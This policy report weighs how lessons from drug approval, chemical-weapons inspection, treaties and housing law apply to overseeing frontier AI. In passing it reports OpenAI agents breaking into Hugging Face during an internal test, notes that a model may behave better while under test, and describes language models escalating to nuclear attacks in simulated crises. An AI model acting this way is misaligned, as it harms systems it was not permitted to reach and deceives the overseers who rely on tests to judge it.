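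In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd found that counties that gained clean-energy factories under Biden gave Kamala Harris no more of the vote in 2024 than similar counties without them. They then interviewed people around battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly credited the states, and believed the plants would go ahead without federal help. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. In Michigan, opponents of the plant unseated three township officials, while in Kentucky the state had bought the land long before and there was no local board to vote out.

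This evidence limits Patashnik's claim but doesn't refute it. Drug companies know which law sets their review deadlines, and California's estate agents pay for lawsuits under the housing laws. Battery workers had less reason to connect their jobs with Congress, and many had not yet been hired when the researchers visited Michigan. Even well-informed supporters can put party loyalty first, as the 14 Republicans did.

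International agreements seem to last longer when they are harder to approve. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012. Only 5 per cent were treaties, which need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which do not. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. His explanation is that a president who fights for 67 votes shows other governments that he means to keep the promise. His controls for subject, country and president only partly rule out the possibility that presidents save the treaty procedure for promises they were more likely to keep anyway.

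The missile treaties don't fit this finding well. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, the ban on intermediate-range missiles and New START, but all three have ended. The Strategist, an Australian security journal, blames governments for choosing to leave such agreements, not failures in how the agreements worked.

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 and found that, on average, a member's departure did not make an organisation more likely to close. Losing a founding member did, but losing an economically powerful member was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members reformed or drew together. The United States was both a founding and an economically powerful member of the WHO, so the study gives no clear forecast for that organisation. It also cites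 earlier work showing that organisations with large secretariats are less likely to close. That favours the chemical weapons inspectorate over the biological weapons treaty's tiny support unit, although the biological treaty has survived for half a century without any means of checking compliance.

### Money, luck and timing

Several things besides strategy could explain these results. Money helped California's housing activists, who raised tens of millions of dollars over a decade, but the pandemic lobby spent more freely and won little. Luck also mattered, since SB 79 got exactly the votes it needed on seven occasions. If one senator had changed sides, the same concessions might now look like a mistake.

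The chemical weapons treaty passed under a president who wanted it. Four years later, the biological protocol reached its last stage under an administration that distrusted such treaties. Political systems also differ between countries. Auckland allowed denser building on three-quarters of its residential land in one plan, while California needed three bills to open land near some of its stations. New Zealand has one legislative chamber and no state governments, so better campaigning may explain little of the gap.

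The successful coalitions also used several strategies at once. The chemical treaty had industry support, concessions to senators, votes from both parties and a fixed starting date, and nobody can say which of these it could have done without. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of eight strategies. Closely matched pairs are more informative because more of their circumstances are the same. The user fees and PAHPA went through the same Congress with the same kind of expiry clause, so comparing them gives better evidence about renewal dates than comparing either with a treaty.

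## Which strategies fit AI oversight

AI differs from the older fields in ways that affect which strategies carry over. A few very rich companies build the leading models, and they disagree with each other about regulation. The technology changes far faster than a five-year renewal cycle. Specialists disagree about how likely the worst harms are, and nobody has a settled way to check what a developer does with a model. The United States and China each fear that restraint would let the other get ahead.

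| Strategy | How it fits AI |
|---|---|
| Returning with a narrower bill | It passed SB 53, but the Hugging Face attack then fell outside the narrowed text |
| Paying the blocking interest | Developers want one national standard, so reformers have something to trade |
| Support from the regulated industry | Some developers will back a bill, but no association speaks for them all |
| Votes from both parties | Possible, since members of both parties are negotiating federal bills |
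| A renewal date | Works for powers that companies want renewed, but technical thresholds need updating much sooner |
| Private rules before the law | Developers already publish safety frameworks, but nobody turns away a company that ignores its own |
| Acting fast after a disaster | Promising, since OpenAI asked for a stronger law soon after the Hugging Face attack |
| Protest with technical negotiators | Disputed among AI safety advocates themselves |

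### Disclosure on the model of trial reporting

Trial reporting is the closest precedent for the AI laws in California and New York, and enforcement was its main weakness. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) also cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

Larger fines would not solve this on their own. At the trial law's original rate of $10,000 a day, a company that posted its results a year late would owe $3.65 million. California's limit for an AI developer is $1 million per violation, so a developer that hid an incident for a year might owe less than that company. But fines do little if, as at the FDA, nobody imposes them. Large customers could have more influence, as medical journals did over trial registration. For example, federal agencies could refuse to buy models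 from a developer with an overdue report.

Auditors would need more than the companies' own summaries. Turner's team could show that journals had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants only because the FDA held the full set of trials. SB 53 doesn't give auditors the test records behind developers' published summaries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the FDA also publishes its own analysis of company data, which sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. As with drug trials, developers could also be required to register their planned tests for dangerous abilities before running them, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

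A public league table of AI developers would have few entries, and ranking them by number of incidents could easily penalize those that look for and report problems. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it would rank below a rival that had never looked for any incidents. Counting late and missing reports would be fairer. California could make this possible by publishing the date of each incident report while keeping the technical details confidential.

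Deadlines are also harder to set for AI reports than for trial reports. A trial ends when researchers take the last measurement, whereas a developer may keep changing a model for as long as people use it. Legislators could tie the reporting duty to events that leave a record, such as the end of a training run or the first use of a model inside the company.

### Inspection on the chemical industry's terms

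Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly to protect their exports, and AI developers now have their own reason to want written rules. In 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in America, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not enforce the rule, so it shut the models down for weeks. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called the system of voluntary reviews "a licensing system in disguise". No public standard defined when a model was too dangerous, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

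Londoño opposes FDA-style approval too, but thinks a process set out in law would at least give companies stated reasons and a chance to appeal. That could be the basis for a bargain in which developers admit inspectors and the government gives up the power to stop a model without explaining why.

Inspectors would also need something to count, as chemical inspectors count tonnes of chemicals. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that train and run large models. Hatz describes the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checking an AI treaty could be about as hard as checking nuclear ones, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Chips are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones, but they are not radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium. A finished model can also leak as a computer file,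 which counting chips would not reveal.

Drug companies' worry that inspectors could take their secrets applies to AI too. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, hold most of its value, and a visitor could copy them. Managed access could let inspectors run tests on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biology for other reasons. Many governments and companies are involved, research has spread widely, and the same work serves peaceful and military ends. They expect AI to be even harder to verify. The comparison is weaker for frontier developers, since a few companies with very large data centres are more like the chemical industry than like thousands of scattered biology laboratories.

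Practice visits like those at chemical plants would be a cheap way to find out. One or two willing AI developers could host the first ones.

The risk is that companies will design inspections that find nothing. Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) noted that when testing requirements matched what leading developers wanted, opponents called them regulatory capture, meaning that the companies had gained control of their regulator. Independent expertise is the best protection, and governments have little of it in AI. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. By comparison, New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026.

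Because the AI companies are divided, they are less likely to capture their regulators, but a bargain with them is harder to reach. The chemical industry had one association that could speak for most of it, whereas OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing election campaigns. Rivals will see an inspection system that only Anthropic helped design as an attempt to disadvantage them, so reformers would need at least one company from each side to help design it.

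### Preemption

Wiener spent seven years asking California to override its cities on housing, then wrote an AI law that his allies are defending against Congress. This looks like choosing whichever government agrees with him, and developers can use his housing argument against California, because its AI rules, like the cities' housing rules, affect people who cannot vote there.

That argument supports a national rule, but not the absence of any rule. SB 79 replaced the cities' limits with the state's own and left cities free to allow more building than the state requires. The 2025 House ban on state AI laws offered no replacement. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of 2026 comes closer to SB 79 because it includes federal duties, but it would stop states from going further. A federal minimum that states could exceed would match SB 79 most closely, but the industry has the most reason to resist it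 because the strictest state could still set the rules for everyone.

Letting states set different rules is also useful while the technology is changing quickly. Carpenter and Ezell describe federalism as a form of experiment, and worry that regulators learn less once every jurisdiction has the same rules. Different rules do not always start a race to the bottom. European drug regulation was once looser than American, but it moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it stricter.

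Preemption is also the most valuable thing safety advocates can offer the industry, and they can offer it only once. The earlier cases suggest that Congress should override state law only on subjects the federal law itself regulates, and that the override should expire so that developers have to bargain again for its renewal.

The industry has less reason to accept the offer if it can get the same result without giving anything up. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. That law does not deal with catastrophic risk, but a victory for xAI would encourage challenges to laws that do.

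### An FDA for AI

Some specialists want the government to approve AI models before companies release them. Hinton called for this in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). He said that a drug company has to do roughly a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least as much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

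The idea had already come close to official policy. That spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". President Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity that he was due to sign on 21 May, telling reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30. It also says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

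Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on the FDA's review deadlines, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The power to refuse lets the regulator insist on good tests. It also gives companies with new products on the way a reason to behave well, because they will need the regulator's approval again. That incentive should work on AI developers, who release new models often, but most of the other conditions for approval regulation are weaker in AI.

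| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | A molecule stays the same | Developers and users modify models after release |
| Known companies | Each drug has a registered sponsor | The main developers are known, but many others adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the danger | Doctors know the common harms and can count them in large trials | Tests look for harms that somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better while under test |
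| A regulator that sees the tests | Trials in people need the FDA's permission | Developers mostly choose what to show |
| Little hidden activity | Insurers and doctors avoid unapproved drugs | Computing providers can notice huge training runs, but not every small or foreign project |
| Danger that begins with sale | An abandoned drug sits on a shelf | Thieves can steal an unreleased model |

Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A check at the point of sale would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

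Drugs also have safeguards beyond the regulator. The AI Now Institute observes that doctors have a duty to their patients, and that insurers and whistleblowers keep watch where the FDA is lax. Medicare, for example, refused to pay for Aduhelm. Few businesses that buy AI have a duty like a doctor's to the people it affects.

A legal requirement for approval does little good if the regulator accepts thin evidence, and the FDA's record on AI medical devices is a warning. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the agency had allowed onto the American market by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. One reason is that many devices reach the market by showing that they are similar to an older device.

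Approval is most practical in cybersecurity. Just Security argues that regulators can test hacking ability more objectively than help with a biological weapon, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or does not. Trump's order already tells the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a secret test of hacking ability and set the level at which a model needs review. Just Security recommends making that review compulsory, because a voluntary one would not bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. The test would measure what a model can do, but not whether it would do it unasked, and a company would struggle to challenge a result based on secret criteria.

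Hinton and the more cautious scholars disagree about how much time remains. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could act only after a product was on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could use lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reports, to learn what a stricter system would need. They concede that the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough. Hinton guesses that things could become much worse within a year or two, which would not leave governments time to learn gradually.

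### Institutions before rules

Anton Leicht, a German policy researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the defeat of SB 1047, arguing in a 2024 essay that safety advocates had asked for binding rules too early. Rules against future harms impose costs at once, while their benefits are not yet visible. To win such rules, advocates have to make frightening predictions, and they lose credibility if those predictions don't come true. Leicht thought this had already happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens. Campaigning early also unites opponents, and many of SB 1047's critics stayed hostile even after Wiener made concessions.

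Leicht preferred government bodies such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which test models and advise ministers. They met little resistance, gathered expertise, and would be trusted sources of advice when a better opportunity came. Britain's institute kept its support when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Leicht accepted that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

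Later events have partly contradicted Leicht. Meta fought SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53 a year later, so the first campaign did not harden every opponent. Institutions can also be fragile. The White House pandemic office was backed by statute and still lost all its staff, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI institute, removing "safety" from its title. New York's new office looks sturdier because the law assigns it duties and funds it through a fee. Leicht thought the right moment would come when the risks were more tangible, and they have been since the Hugging Face attack.

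### A mass movement

In 2025 Leicht also argued against trying to build a popular movement. His piece, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, came out as organisers were preparing to build one. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he believes the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. It might also take up so many causes that it stopped working on the risk of catastrophe, its original purpose.

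Organisers reply that the quiet approach has not worked. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that are organised will shape the result. But fear of extinction draws small crowds. A march on Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted a couple of hundred people at most. In polling by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

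Some campaigners would therefore lead with everyday harms such as lost jobs, damage to children and the data centres being built near people's homes. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, calls these "side roads" to the same destination. Leicht's objection has some support here. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes safety concerns as a very junior partner in the coalition against AI, behind environmental and labour groups with bigger lobbies. The bill it examines for an American moratorium includes strict export controls but no provisions for reaching an international treaty. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence.

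These groups can still support the same clause for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They also warn that politicians start to see experts who quarrel in public as one more set of interest groups, and cite the disputes that divided nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s.

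The coalition of youth groups, unions and researchers behind SB 53 supported incident reports and whistleblower protection, which are useful both to people worried about chatbots and to people worried about extinction. By contrast, a local ban on data centres does little to control a model that already exists. Allies with narrower aims may also leave once they have won, as most of the parents who campaigned against fallout did after the 1963 test ban treaty.

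### The nuclear comparison and who should lead

Critics have good reasons to object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which Hatz sets out in her review. AI is useful throughout the economy, and its software is hard for inspectors to detect. Experts disagree about its dangers, whereas governments had seen what happened at Hiroshima. These objections apply most strongly to the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can measure uranium.

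Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because we can learn from past failures too. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, by one interpretation because the plan would have made the American lead permanent. China would have the same reason to refuse an AI agreement that froze countries' current ranking in AI. The nuclear comparison is less useful as a blueprint, and most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency include this caveat.

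Fujimoto and Benz think AI researchers should lead the work on military uses of AI because diplomats and weapons inspectors lack the tools. They cite an experiment in which five language models, all now obsolete, played national leaders in simulated crises. Every model escalated to some degree, and most of them had a few runs that ended in violent or nuclear attacks. Because no test could rule this out in another country's military AI, they suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to build AI. Their hypothesis, which they say needs testing, is that computing power may track danger more closely in military AI than in general-purpose models.

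They also face objections from arms control scholars that inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, that limits can upset a balance that was keeping the peace, and that no treaty removes the conflict that made countries arm. Fujimoto and Benz answer that these difficulties make the risks more urgent. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that trying will work. The test ban raises another doubt, since the scientists who agreed at Geneva in 1958 soon split along national lines. Many leading AI researchers also work for the companies that an agreement would restrict.

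Researchers can still do useful work before any treaty. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits and recommend confidence-building measures, in which rivals exchange information without promising to give anything up. Rivals could also share safety techniques, though Hatz draws on a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China to show a limit. Simple techniques passed between rivals fairly easily, but complex ones required close technical work and considerable trust because each side risked exposing its secrets.
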